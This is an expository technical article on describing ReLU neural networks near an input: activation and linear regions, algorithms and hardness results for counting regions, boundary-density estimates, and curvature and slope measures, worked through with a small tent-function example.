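# Describing what a neural network does near an input: linear regions, curvature, neuron bases and sampling

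## What a neural network computes near one input

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another. The input might be the pixel values of a photograph, and the output a score for each kind of object the photograph could show. Adjustable numbers, called weights, determine which function the network computes, and there are usually too many of them for anyone to tell from the full formula what it does. Researchers therefore often study the narrower question of how the output changes when one particular input changes slightly. An answer to this question is a local description of the network. Some local descriptions divide the space of inputs into pieces on which the network is exactly linear, some measure slope and curvature directly, and others sample inputs or weights at random and collect statistics. All of them use the same few definitions.

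### The local affine map

A feedforward network passes its input through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies the vector it receives by a matrix of weights and adds a vector of constants, the biases. Every layer except the last then applies a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function, to each coordinate separately. These earlier layers are the hidden layers, each of their coordinates is a neuron, and the number that enters a neuron's activation function is its pre-activation. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is the activation function max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU network with two hidden layers has the form

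f(x) = W₃ ReLU(W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃.

A map of the form Wx + b is affine, though much of the literature says "linear" and means the same thing. Without the ReLUs, f would collapse into a single affine map. With them it still does so near almost every input. Take one input x, run the network, and record for each neuron whether its pre-activation is positive (the neuron is on) or not (it is off). The resulting list is the activation pattern at x. A neuron that is on outputs its pre-activation and a neuron that is off outputs zero, so at this x the ReLU of a layer has the same effect as a diagonal matrix D with a 1 for every neuron that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off. *What training reveals about neural network complexity* (2021) writes the network in this way:

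f(x) = W₃D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃.

Multiplying out gives f(x) = Wx + b, with

W = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁ and b = W₃D₂W₂D₁b₁ + W₃D₂b₂ + b₃.

*Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* (Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues, 2022) describes the same step as masking, which means setting to zero each weight-matrix row that belongs to a neuron that is off, then multiplying the matrices.

The same W and b hold for every input with the same activation pattern, because they depend on x only through the pattern. The set of inputs that share a pattern is called an activation region. Each neuron constrains the region by one linear inequality (its pre-activation is either above zero or not). Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019) use this in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* to show that the region is a convex polyhedron, a shape with flat sides and no dents that may extend infinitely.

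The Jacobian J of the network at x is the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes as input coordinate j changes, so each row is the gradient of one output. Inside an activation region, J equals W (Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues, 2020, *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks*). Standard software computes J by automatic differentiation, so nobody has to mask matrices by hand to find W. The offset is then b = f(x) − Jx.

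### A tent with three neurons

The smallest useful example has one input, one output and three hidden neurons:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 2).

The network's graph is shaped like a tent, staying at zero up to x = 0, rising to 1 at x = 1, then falling back to zero at x = 2 and staying there. The first layer has weights (1, 1, 1) and biases (0, −1, −2), and the output layer has weights (1, −2, 1) and no bias.

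At x = 1.5, the three pre-activations are 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5, so the first two neurons are on and the third is off. Masking removes the third neuron, leaving a slope of 1 − 2 = −1 and an offset of (1)(0) + (−2)(−1) = 2. Near this input, f(x) = 2 − x, which gives f(1.5) = 0.5. The other stretches of the line work the same way.

| Inputs | Neurons on | W | b | f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 0 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
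| 0 < x ≤ 1 | first | 1 | 0 | x |
| 1 < x ≤ 2 | first and second | −1 | 2 | 2 − x |
| x > 2 | all three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three neurons allow eight on-off patterns, but only four occur. The second neuron is on when the input exceeds 1 and the third when it exceeds 2, so the third is never on while the second is off. Sattelberg and colleagues' example with two inputs, x and y, also has an impossible pattern. One of its two neurons switches on where x + y passes −1 and the other where x + y passes 0, so there are three regions and only three of the four patterns occur.

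### Activation regions and linear regions

A linear region is a maximal connected set of inputs on which the network computes a single affine function. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) defines the boundary between these regions as the set of inputs where the gradient is discontinuous. The tent's boundary consists of the points 0, 1 and 2, which separate four linear regions. In this example, they are the same as the four activation regions.

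Activation regions and linear regions need not coincide. For example, we can add two neurons to the tent that both compute ReLU(x − 0.5), one with output weight 1 and the other with −1. Their contributions cancel at every input, so f is unchanged. But both neurons switch on at x = 0.5, so there are now two activation patterns between 0 and 1. The network therefore has five activation regions but still only four linear regions.

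Neurons need not be identical for their kinks to cancel. ReLU(x − 0.5) − ReLU(0.5 − x) equals the straight line x − 0.5 everywhere, although each term has a kink. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) gives the general condition for a network with one hidden layer. When several neurons switch at the same hyperplane (a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the input space), each one's pre-activation is a multiple cᵢ of the pre-activation of one chosen neuron among them. If aᵢ are the output weights, the kinks cancel exactly when the sum of aᵢcᵢ over all of these neurons with positive cᵢ equals the sum over those with negative cᵢ. In the example above, both sums are 1.

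Stargalla and colleagues found six non-equivalent definitions of "linear region" in the literature. In one of their examples, a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each computes max(−y, min(0, −x)) from two inputs x and y, and the count ranges from three to seven depending on the definition. The function has three flat pieces, on which it equals 0, −x and −y. The −y piece is not convex, so a division into convex pieces needs four. The activation patterns divide the −y piece into three, for a total of five regions, and two more patterns occur only on half-lines, which have no area, bringing the count to seven. Some papers don't require a region to be connected. Under that definition, the tent has three regions, because f is zero on both of its outer stretches.

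Authors do not always say which count they mean. Lee and colleagues use "linear region" for an activation region and "complete linear region" for the maximal set, and *The Geometry of ReLU Networks through the ReLU Transition Graph* (2025) also defines a linear region by its activation pattern. Other papers assume that the two kinds of region are the same. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) states this assumption and notes that it fails for a network in which a whole layer is off for some inputs. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) calls the assumption mild because it holds for all weights except a set of measure zero, which randomly drawn weights would fall in with probability zero.

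Activation regions and linear regions do not seem to match one-to-one, even for generic weights. For example, in g(x) = ReLU(−ReLU(x) − 1), the inner neuron switches on at x = 0, but the outer pre-activation never rises above −1. So g is zero everywhere, with two activation regions but only one linear region. Small changes to the weights don't change this, so such exceptions occupy a positive volume of weight space. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) prove in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* that the number of activation regions is an upper bound on the number of linear regions, and that for generic weights *most* activation regions lie in different linear regions. In practice the two counts are usually close.

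### Slope, curvature and the choice of space

Slope is how fast the output changes as the input moves, and curvature is how fast the slope changes. The function 100x is steep but has no curvature. Lee and colleagues likewise note that a stable gradient can be large or small, as long as it stays roughly constant in the neighbourhood of the input. In a ReLU network the slope is constant inside each linear region, so all the curvature is at the boundaries between regions. For the tent, the slope changes by +1, −2 and +1 at the three boundary points.

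Besides its space of inputs, a network has a space of vectors for each hidden layer, and the part of the network above that layer is a function on that space. Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, work mostly in these hidden-layer spaces. They record which neurons are on from some layer L upwards, and these patterns divide the space of vectors that enter layer L into regions. In one case they plotted a slice through the 40,768-dimensional space at a late layer of an image classifier, with boundaries from all the later neurons. They note that starting from an earlier layer would have produced many more boundaries.

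For the tent, the number of linear regions depends on this choice. Its three pre-activations span a three-dimensional space, which the ReLUs divide into eight regions, each with its own linear map to the output. The inputs form a straight line through that space and meet only four of the eight regions. After the ReLUs, the rest of the network is the linear map h₁ − 2h₂ + h₃, which has a single region.

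The Jacobian and the linear regions are properties of the function f, so any two networks that compute f share them. Activation regions depend on the weights used to compute f, as the cancelling pair showed, and so does the size of a neuron's output. If we multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten and divide its outgoing weights by ten, its output becomes ten times larger, but f and all the activation patterns stay the same. Properties of the function are enough for predicting the network's output, but someone who wants to know how the network arrives at that output may well care about the weights too.

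The exact statements about regions don't hold for most current language models. *Ghost in the Kernel* (2026) recounts how these models moved from ReLU to GELU and later to relatives such as SwiGLU. GELU multiplies x by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and SwiGLU multiplies one affine map of the input by a smoothed ReLU (called Swish or SiLU) of another. GELU and Swish are infinitely differentiable, as *Deep Neural Networks with General Activations* (2025) notes, and neither is exactly straight on any interval. Even in a model that keeps ReLU, attention, which combines information from different words, rules out exact regions because it multiplies vectors computed from the input by proportions also computed from the input. In *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, Golden (2025) finds a matrix that reproduces a language model's output almost perfectly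 at one input, but the match fails for neighbouring inputs, so "locally linear" in his title is a weaker claim than it is for a ReLU network.

### What a local description is for

Interpretability research, which tries to explain what trained networks do and how, uses local descriptions for several purposes. The oldest is to explain a single output. Each row of an image classifier's Jacobian has one entry per pixel, so it can be displayed as an image that shows which pixels push a given score up or down. Sattelberg and colleagues made such images for four networks trained on handwritten digits and compared them to simple saliency maps, the usual name for this type of display. *Circuit Tracing*, from 2025, uses a more elaborate method that draws a graph of the steps by which a language model handles one prompt. The method replaces parts of the model with a substitute that is easier to interpret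 and holds the attention proportions fixed at their values for that prompt, which makes the connections in the graph linear.

Black and colleagues were instead looking for units of meaning. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. For example, one neuron in their image classifier responds to both dog noses and metal poles. They proposed regions as a better unit. They reasoned that the network applies one affine map within each region, and that neighbouring regions should have similar maps and therefore similar meanings.

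Local descriptions also predict the effects of small changes to the input. For a ReLU network, the distance from x to the nearest point where some neuron switches is the smallest value of |z|/‖∇z‖ over all neurons, where z is the neuron's pre-activation at x and ∇z is its gradient with respect to the input. At x = 1.5 in the tent, this distance is 0.5, and the formula 2 − x holds from 1 to 2. Lee and colleagues treat the distance as a guaranteed radius and correctly call it a lower bound, since the same affine map can hold farther out. In the tent with the cancelling pair, the distance at x = 0.6 is 0.1 because a neuron switches at 0.5, but the affine map holds out to a distance of 0.4.

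Hanin and Rolnick also suggest that two inputs closer together than the typical distance to a boundary are unlikely to be classified differently. This is only a heuristic. If a classifier outputs yes wherever the tent is higher than one half, its output changes at 0.5 and 1.5. These points are in the middle of linear regions, so two inputs can be classified differently even when they are much closer to each other than to any boundary.

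Describing a network locally therefore requires choosing a space, either the inputs or a hidden layer, and a neighbourhood within it. At x = 0.9 the tent has slope 1, but a step of 0.2 to the right crosses the peak, and the average slope from 0 to 2 is zero although the function is never flat in between. A single activation region is often a very small neighbourhood. On the digit images, Sattelberg and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of inputs shared their affine map with another. One can instead use a ball of fixed radius, a line between two data points, or the whole data set.

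The last choice is which quantity to measure: the Jacobian, the jumps in it, the number of regions, or the spread of outputs over random samples. These are not automatically interchangeable. Shrinking the tent to a hundredth of its height divides every slope and jump by 100 but leaves the number of regions at four. Hanin and Rolnick nonetheless call the density of regions a "convenient proxy" for how complex or smooth a network is near an input, which Gamba and colleagues dispute.

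## Finding and counting linear regions

We have to find the regions before we can judge whether their density is a good proxy for smoothness. The procedures range from listing every region, which is feasible only for very small networks, to making estimates near one input, which takes little more computation than running the network a few times. Most procedures detect places where a neuron switches, so they find activation regions, and a separate check is needed to tell whether the affine map also changes at those places.

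### Listing every region

In a single hidden layer with K neurons, each neuron switches between on and off at a hyperplane, and the K hyperplanes cut the input space into activation regions. Usually, no input produces most of the 2ᴷ possible on-off patterns. Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Fast and Exact Enumeration of Deep Networks Partitions Regions*, avoid testing every pattern by handling one neuron at a time. Their search starts with the whole input space and checks whether the first neuron's hyperplane passes through it. The check uses a linear program, a standard routine that finds out whether a list of linear equations and inequalities has a solution. If the hyperplane misses the current region, the neuron has the same state throughout, and the search goes on to the next neuron. If the hyperplane passes through, the search splits the region and continues on both sides. Each piece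 that remains after the last neuron is one activation region.

The same search works for later layers. Inside one region of the first layer, the second layer's pre-activations are affine functions of the input, W₂D₁W₁x + W₂D₁b₁ + b₂. Any second-layer neuron that switches there between active and inactive therefore does so across a flat surface, and the search can subdivide the region along these surfaces. A neuron's switching surface bends where it passes from one first-layer region into another.

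Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, find regions by moving from each one to its neighbours. They start with the activation pattern of any input. Only some of the inequalities that define a region correspond to its faces. To find these, they loosen each inequality slightly in turn and use a linear program to check whether the region then extends past the old limit. If it does, the neuron behind that inequality forms a face, and flipping its state gives the pattern of the region on the other side. They add new patterns to a queue and repeat the process for each one until the queue is empty.

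Other programs vary these two schemes. *Computing Linear Regions in Neural Networks with Skip Connections* (2025) extends the tree search to networks in which a layer's output can bypass the next layer. *Towards an Expressivity-Normalized Energy-Demand Comparison of ANNs, RNNs, and SNNs* (2026) restricts every input coordinate to the range from −10 to 10. In *Estimation and Comparison of Linear Regions for ReLU Networks*, Wang (2022) adds a step that joins touching activation regions if they have the same affine map. Stargalla and colleagues found that this rule does not produce the linear regions that Wang defined. They recommend joining two activation regions only if they share a whole face, since regions can also touch only at a corner.

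Balestriero and LeCun state that the running time of their method grows linearly with the number of regions and with the input dimension. For one layer, the time is linear in the number of regions because every branch of the search leads to at least one region, so the search solves at most K linear programs per region. But a layer that applies ReLU to each of its d inputs has 2ᵈ regions, each with its own affine map, because two inputs are in the same region exactly when the same coordinates are positive in both. For d = 784, the number of pixels in a small image of a handwritten digit, that is about 10²³⁶ regions. Any program that lists the regions needs at least one step for each, so a method that is linear in the number of regions still takes exponential time in d here.

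In practice, listing every region becomes infeasible even for small networks. Gaines and Bi listed about 5 million regions, on average, for trained networks with five inputs and four layers of 16 neurons. For a 128-neuron network that predicts house prices from eight inputs, they stopped the search at 8 million regions instead of listing them all.

Exact lists are still useful for checking cheaper methods. Balestriero and LeCun compared theirs with random sampling of inputs on single layers with random weights, giving both methods the same computing time. With two inputs and 128 neurons, sampling found all 127 regions. With eight inputs and 128 neurons it found only 35% of 386,566. Sampling finds large regions quickly, but the cost of finding the small ones grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The totals themselves need some care. As Wang notes, K hyperplanes in general position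 divide d-dimensional space into

C(K,0) + C(K,1) + … + C(K,d)

regions, where C(K,i) is the number of ways to choose i of the K hyperplanes. For 128 lines in a plane this gives 8,257, not 127, so the comparison presumably covers only a bounded part of the input space.

The formula can also be used to detect small numerical errors. It gives 6,885 regions for five inputs and one layer of 16 neurons, but Gaines and Bi report an average of 6,884.87. A few of their runs probably missed a tiny region because of rounding errors.

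### How hard counting is

Regions can sometimes be counted without listing them. For one hidden layer in general position, which includes layers with randomly drawn weights, the binomial sum gives the number directly. But Stargalla and colleagues prove that exact counting for one hidden layer is #P-hard in the worst case, under all six definitions of a region. #P is a class of problems that involve counting solutions, and a #P-hard problem has no polynomial-time algorithm unless a widely believed conjecture is false. Counting is already hard for networks in which every neuron computes a difference xᵢ − xⱼ without a bias, where the hyperplanes are far from general position.

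With two hidden layers, it is NP-hard even to decide whether the network has more than one linear region. The proof turns a logical formula with n yes-or-no variables into a network with n inputs, where 1 stands for yes and 0 for no. The formula is a list of clauses, such as "x₁ or not x₂", that must all hold. The network computes

f(x) = ReLU(T(x) + ε − P(x)), with ε = 1/(n + 1).

T is zero at the corners of the unit cube, where every coordinate is 0 or 1, and negative everywhere else. P adds a penalty of 1 at a corner for each clause that fails there. If some corner satisfies every clause, f equals ε at that corner and is zero far away, so it has several linear regions. If no corner does, f is zero everywhere and has one region. Deciding whether f has one region or several is therefore equivalent to deciding whether the formula has a solution, the standard NP-complete problem. Wang had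 already proved NP-hardness, but only for networks whose depth grows with the number of inputs.

Even approximating the number of regions to within a factor smaller than 2ⁿ + 1 is NP-hard. With one more hidden layer, Stargalla and colleagues make each satisfying corner contribute exactly 2ⁿ regions (defining a linear region as a maximal open connected set), so k solutions give 1 + k2ⁿ regions. An estimate guaranteed to be that accurate would distinguish no solutions from one or more.

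The last two results apply to linear regions but not to activation regions. A network has more than one activation region whenever any first-layer neuron has a nonzero weight, which is quick to check. Counting activation regions exactly is still #P-hard, but it needs only modest memory because a program can check the patterns one at a time and keep a running total. Stargalla and colleagues leave open whether networks trained by gradient descent are easier than the worst case.

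### Two-dimensional slices

One way to compute linear regions exactly is to consider only a small part of the input space. *SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) computes the regions on a polygon in a two-dimensional plane. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024) shows such a plane passing through three training images.

On the plane, the first layer's hyperplanes become straight lines. SplineCam computes every point where two lines cross or a line meets the edge of the polygon, then sorts these points along each line and connects neighbouring ones. This produces a graph whose smallest closed loops are the regions. To find the loops, the program takes an edge and searches for the shortest other path between its ends. An interior edge borders two regions, so the program uses it once in each direction. Inside each region, the program then draws the second layer's lines, using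 the affine map that holds there, and repeats the process through the last layer. For a two-class classifier, the same calculation gives the decision boundary, because the output neuron contributes one more line to each region.

In a plane, n lines cross at most n(n − 1)/2 times, so the work for one set of lines grows with n² rather than exponentially. Humayun and colleagues found 132,000 regions in 134 seconds for a layer with 1,000 neurons and 8,002 inputs. For VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, finding about 1,000 regions took roughly seven minutes. However, the plane is a very small sample of the input space. It contains only the three images that define it and weighted mixtures of them, and regions around other images usually don't appear on it.

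### Following a line

Gamba and colleagues reduce the problem to one dimension. Their search follows a straight line from an input x in a direction v, and jumps from each boundary to the next:

1. Run the network at the current point and record every pre-activation z and the activation pattern.
2. Send the direction v through the network by multiplying it by the masked weight matrices. The biases drop out because they do not change as the input moves. This gives the rate r at which each pre-activation changes along the line.
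3. For each neuron, compute λ = −z/r, the step that would bring its pre-activation to zero. Ignore neurons with r = 0, whose pre-activation stays constant.
4. Take the smallest step ahead over all neurons in all layers, cross that boundary, and start again from the other side.

The search has to start again because the λ values for later layers assume that no earlier neuron has switched, so only the smallest λ is reliable. Suppose we feed the tent function t from the previous section into one more neuron, to get g(x) = ReLU(t(x) − 0.5). Moving right from x = 0.2, the second and third neurons of the first layer have λ = 0.8 and λ = 1.8. The new neuron has pre-activation −0.3 and rate 1, so λ = 0.3, and the nearest boundary is at x = 0.5. The next boundary is at x = 1, where the tent begins to fall. The new neuron's rate changes to −1 there, so it switches again at x = 1.5. The last boundary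 is at x = 2.

This search finds five activation regions to the right of the starting point. But g has only four linear regions there, because the new neuron is off at x = 2 and blocks the first-layer kink from reaching the output.

Earlier studies instead took equally spaced points along a line and counted the distinct activation patterns. In the example, a step of 0.9 gives samples at 0.2, 1.1, 2.0 and 2.9, which miss the region between 0.5 and 1. A smaller step would find it but would need more samples, and one doesn't know in advance how small the step has to be. The samples also don't show exactly where a region begins and ends. The adaptive search gives both ends, and Gamba and colleagues need these to measure how far the function departs from a straight line.

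The search Gamba and colleagues use also has a small step size, a threshold τ. They accept only steps longer than τ because a point on a boundary, or within rounding error of one, could otherwise make the search cross the same boundary repeatedly. They set τ to 10⁻⁶ and used double-precision arithmetic. The search finds every region longer than τ along the line but can skip shorter ones. About 2% of the regions it found had length τ or less, which they consider too few to affect their comparisons. If v runs from one data point to another, λ is a fraction of the distance between them, so the same τ means a longer step when the points are farther apart.

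### Estimating density near a point

*Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (2024) describes an estimate for a small neighbourhood of an input x that covers several directions, where a line covers only one. It uses P perpendicular directions through x and takes two points on each, at distance r on either side of x. These 2P points are the corners of a cross-polytope, which in three dimensions is an octahedron. The estimate counts, layer by layer, the neurons whose pre-activation is positive at some corners and negative at others.

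In the first layer, this test is exact, because a hyperplane passes through the interior of the polytope if and only if the polytope has corners on both sides of it. In later layers the test is approximate, because the earlier layers may have bent the neighbourhood. For example, it fails for the network g around x = 1 with r = 0.6. The corners are 0.4 and 1.6, and the tent has height 0.4 at both. The new neuron is off at both corners, so the test does not count it, although it switches on at 0.5 and off at 1.5. The test therefore finds one boundary when there are three. With r = 0.4, the estimate is correct. *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* accordingly recommends small neighbourhoods for deep convolutional networks. Increasing r also raises the count and makes different places look more alike.

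The test counts neurons rather than regions. Ten hyperplanes passing through a three-dimensional neighbourhood can divide it into as few as 11 regions, if none of them cross inside it, or as many as 176. If P is smaller than the number of inputs, the polytope has fewer dimensions than the input space, so the test can miss a boundary that passes close to x.

In *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, Patel and Montúfar define the density of boundaries at a single point, without choosing a radius. With fixed weights, a point is either on a boundary or not, so they add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every bias, which moves the boundaries at random. The density at x is the expected area of boundary inside a ball around x, divided by the ball's volume, in the limit as the ball shrinks to a point. For one-dimensional input, this is the expected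 number of boundaries per unit length. The local complexity (LC) is the average density over the data.

They derive a formula that one can estimate from samples:

LC ≈ Σᵢ E[ ‖∇zᵢ(x)‖ · ρᵢ(zᵢ(x)) · 1(neuron i is good at x) ].

Here zᵢ(x) is the input to neuron i before the bias, which this notation subtracts instead of adding, so the neuron switches where zᵢ(x) equals the threshold bᵢ. The function ρᵢ is the Gaussian density of that threshold after the noise is added, so it is large when the neuron is close to switching. The gradient norm converts thresholds into distances. Where zᵢ changes quickly, a given range of thresholds corresponds to a narrow strip of inputs, so the boundary is more concentrated. A neuron is "good" if a path of active neurons connects it to the output. The line search counts the first-layer neuron in g that switches at x = 2, but this condition excludes it. The expectation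 is over inputs and noise.

The result depends heavily on σ, so it makes little sense to compare values computed with different σ. For the tent at x = 0.9, the nearest boundary is 0.1 away. With σ = 0.1, the density is about 2.4 boundaries per unit length. With σ = 0.01, it is practically zero because the noise almost never moves the boundary that far. With σ = 1, it is about 0.9, and all three neurons contribute substantially, so the measure is no longer very local. Patel and Montúfar also prove that LC is at most 1/(σ√(2π)) times the sum of the neurons' average gradient norms, a bound that doubles when σ halves.

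The density can also change while the function stays the same. If we scale the tent's second neuron up tenfold and its outgoing weight down to match, noise of a fixed size moves the boundary only a tenth as far. With σ = 0.1, the density at x = 0.9 falls from 2.4 to practically zero. Averaging over inputs spread evenly around the boundary removes most of this effect, because the density becomes higher over a narrower strip, but averaging over data that lie mostly on one side of the boundary does not.

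### Worst-case bounds and connections between regions

Researchers began counting linear regions to learn what deep networks can represent. According to Stargalla and colleagues, the first bounds on the number of regions in terms of a network's architecture came from two 2014 papers, one by Pascanu and colleagues and one by Montúfar and colleagues. *A Lower Bound for the Number of Linear Regions* (2025) restates the Montúfar result that, for suitable weights, the number of regions grows polynomially with width but exponentially with depth.

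The construction folds the input. The tent maps the intervals from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 onto the same heights, so a single kink in the next layer appears twice in the input, as it did in g. Each layer can repeat the fold and multiply the number of copies. In Wang's version, with d inputs and n neurons per layer, every hidden layer except the last multiplies the number of regions by ⌊n/d⌋ᵈ, where the brackets mean rounding down. With two inputs and ten layers of six neurons, 60 neurons in total, this gives 9⁹, or about 387 million regions.

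A similar argument limits the number of regions along a line. Each first-layer neuron can switch only once on a line, so n₁ neurons produce at most n₁ + 1 pieces. Within each piece, a second-layer neuron can again switch only once. The limit in *Expressivity Saturation* (2026) is therefore the product of (width + 1) over all hidden layers, which is 274,625 for three layers of 64 neurons. Such bounds depend only on the architecture, and networks with random weights typically have far fewer regions than the maximum. Balestriero and LeCun call the existing bounds loose and uninformative.

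Gaines and Bi study how the regions fit together using a graph with one node per region and an edge between any two regions that share a face. They prove that, for all weights except a set of measure zero, a region has at most 2d neighbours on average, where d is the input dimension. This bound equals the number of faces of a d-dimensional cube and does not depend on the network's width or depth. An individual region can have many more neighbours; *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Simple Polytopes* (2023) states that the maximum for a fully connected network is the number of neurons, and constructs cases that reach it.

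Every face borders two regions, so the average number of neighbours per region is twice the number of faces divided by the number of regions. The tent has three boundary points and four regions, for an average of 1.5, below the limit of 2. Gaines and Bi extend this count to any dimension by adding one neuron at a time and counting the regions and faces that each new neuron's boundary splits. SplineCam's slices are consistent with the result, as their regions have about four edges on average.

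Gaines and Bi also bound the number of faces one must cross to get from any region to any other. In a network with L hidden layers of at most m neurons each, (m + 1)ᴸ crossings are enough, regardless of the number of inputs. This is plausible because a straight path between two regions passes through at most (m + 1)ᴸ regions.

They suggest that the number of crossings measures distance better than the number of neurons whose states differ. In g, the patterns at x = 0.2 and x = 1.7 differ in only one neuron, but the path between them crosses three boundaries. Two of these belong to the same neuron, which switches and then switches back, so comparing the patterns misses both crossings. Counting crossings includes them, but it still gives every boundary the same weight, however much the slope changes there.

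Gaines and Bi found that in networks trained on house prices, digits and small photographs, regions containing training data tend to have more than 2d neighbours. They can't fully explain why.

### The methods compared

| Method | Cost | What it counts | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full enumeration (Balestriero and LeCun; Gaines and Bi) | Up to one linear program per neuron for every region | All activation regions | Does not finish, except for small networks with few inputs |
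| Planar slice (Humayun and colleagues) | Grows with the square of the number of lines | Activation regions on a polygon | The plane misses most regions near the data |
| Adaptive line search (Gamba and colleagues) | One pass through the network per region crossed | Activation regions along a line | Can skip regions shorter than τ, and counts switches that don't affect the output |
| Equally spaced samples on a line | One pass per sample | Distinct activation patterns | Misses regions shorter than the step |
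| Corner test (*Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*) | 2P passes per input | Neurons that differ between corners | Misses boundaries where earlier layers fold the neighbourhood |
| Density with noisy biases (Patel and Montúfar) | One gradient per neuron for every sampled input and noise draw | Expected amount of boundary per unit volume | Changes with σ and with the scale of individual neurons |

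## Measuring slope and curvature directly

The counts in the previous section give every boundary equal weight. To measure curvature, we have to weight each boundary by the change in slope there.

### Curvature as jumps in slope

The second derivative of a ReLU network is zero inside each linear region and has no ordinary value at a boundary, where the slope jumps. Mathematicians describe such a jump with the Dirac delta δ(x − s), a unit of mass concentrated at the point s. If a piecewise linear function of one input changes slope by c₁, c₂, … at the points s₁, s₂, …, then

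f″(x) = Σᵢ cᵢ δ(x − sᵢ) and ∫|f″(x)| dx = Σᵢ |cᵢ|.

The integral is the function's total curvature, which is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 for the tent. Without the absolute values, upward and downward bends would cancel.

Multiplying the tent by 10 raises the total curvature to 40 but leaves the number of linear regions at four. The number of regions can also grow a lot while the total curvature barely changes. Suppose we add 100 neurons to the tent that switch on at 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and so on up to 1.99, with output weights alternating between +0.001 and −0.001. Each neuron adds a boundary, so the function has 104 linear regions. But each pair of neurons raises the function by only 0.001 × 0.02, and the 50 pairs together raise it by at most 0.001. The total curvature rises from 4 to 4.1.

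Other measures based on activation patterns alone behave like the region count. *Complexity for deep neural networks and other characteristics of deep feature representations* (Janik and Witaszczyk, 2020) computes the entropy of a layer's activation patterns over the data, which is higher when the patterns are more varied. For inputs spread evenly from 0 to 2, the tent has two equally likely patterns and an entropy of 1 bit. Multiplying the tent by 10 doesn't change the entropy, but the 100 tiny neurons raise it to about 6.7 bits.

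Total curvature also has a sensible limit when a network approximates a smooth function. If we approximate x² between 0 and 1 by N straight pieces of equal width, their slopes are 1/N, 3/N and so on up to (2N − 1)/N, for a total change of 2 − 2/N. As the number of pieces grows without limit, this total approaches 2, the integral of the second derivative of x² over the interval. In *Implicit Rugosity Regularization via Data Augmentation*, LeJeune, Balestriero and colleagues (2019) similarly argue against counting regions because an infinitely wide network can have infinitely many regions while a measure of slope changes stays finite.

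With several inputs, each jump also has a direction. Take a network with one output and two regions that share a face, with slopes W₋ and W₊. The network is continuous, so the two affine maps agree everywhere on the face, and W₊ − W₋ gives zero for any movement within it. The difference must therefore point along the face's unit normal n, the vector of length 1 perpendicular to the face. We can write it as c times n, where c is the size of the jump. The matrix of second derivatives, called the Hessian, is then

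∇²f = Σ c n nᵀ δ_face,

where the sum runs over all faces and δ_face spreads one unit of mass over each unit of a face's area. The outer product n nᵀ is the matrix with entries nᵢnⱼ. Multiplying it by any direction within the face gives zero, so the function bends across the face but not along it.

When only one neuron switches at the face, c = a‖∇z‖. Here ∇z is the gradient of the neuron's pre-activation, and a is the rate at which the network's output changes with the neuron's output. For example, 0.1 ReLU(3x + 4y − 5) has a = 0.1 and ‖∇z‖ = 5, so c = 0.5. The normal n is (0.6, 0.8), and n nᵀ has rows (0.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64).

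To get the total curvature in a volume of input space, we multiply each face's area by |c| and add up the results. If we set every |c| to 1, we get the total area of the region boundaries, which is one definition of region density. Density is therefore a good proxy for curvature only if |c| is similar at most faces, or at least has a similar average in the places we compare.

Automatic differentiation can't find this curvature in a ReLU network, because it uses the affine map of the current region and so returns a Hessian of zero at practically every input. Practical measures instead compare the network at two or more points.

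### Measuring slope

The mean slope is the average norm of the Jacobian over the data,

(1/n) Σᵢ ‖J(xᵢ)‖_F,

where the Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It takes one Jacobian per input, which usually means one backward pass through the network for each output. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2022), in *Why neural networks find simple solutions*, square the norm before averaging and call the result geometric complexity:

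GC = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖J(xᵢ)‖_F².

For classifiers, they use the outputs before the final step that turns scores into probabilities.

In a ReLU network, GC is the average of ‖W‖_F² over the linear regions, weighted by the share of the data in each. As with any average, a random batch of inputs gives an unbiased estimate, which is enough to justify using a batch in place of the whole data set. Dherin and colleagues infer that the two give the same value if the batch has the same share of points in every region, but this condition rarely holds in practice because, as with the digit images, two inputs seldom share an affine map.

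Neither the mean slope nor the GC measures curvature. Dherin and colleagues note that the GC of an affine map Ax + b is ‖A‖_F², regardless of the data. On inputs between 0 and 2, the straight line f(x) = x has a mean slope of 1 and a GC of 1. The tent, whose slope is 1 on one half of the interval and −1 on the other, has the same values.

For one input spread evenly over an interval, the mean squared slope equals the square of the average slope plus the variance of the slope. All of the line's GC comes from the first term and all of the tent's from the second. Comparing mean squared slopes can therefore show a difference in bending between two networks that pass through the same two data points. Their average slopes between the points are equal, so any difference in mean squared slope over that stretch must come from the variance. A function that rises from 0 to 2 over the same interval in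 a straight line has a mean squared slope of 1. One that climbs from 0 to 3 at the midpoint and then falls to 2 has a mean squared slope of 5. This comparison requires measuring the slope throughout the stretch, but GC uses only the slopes at the data points.

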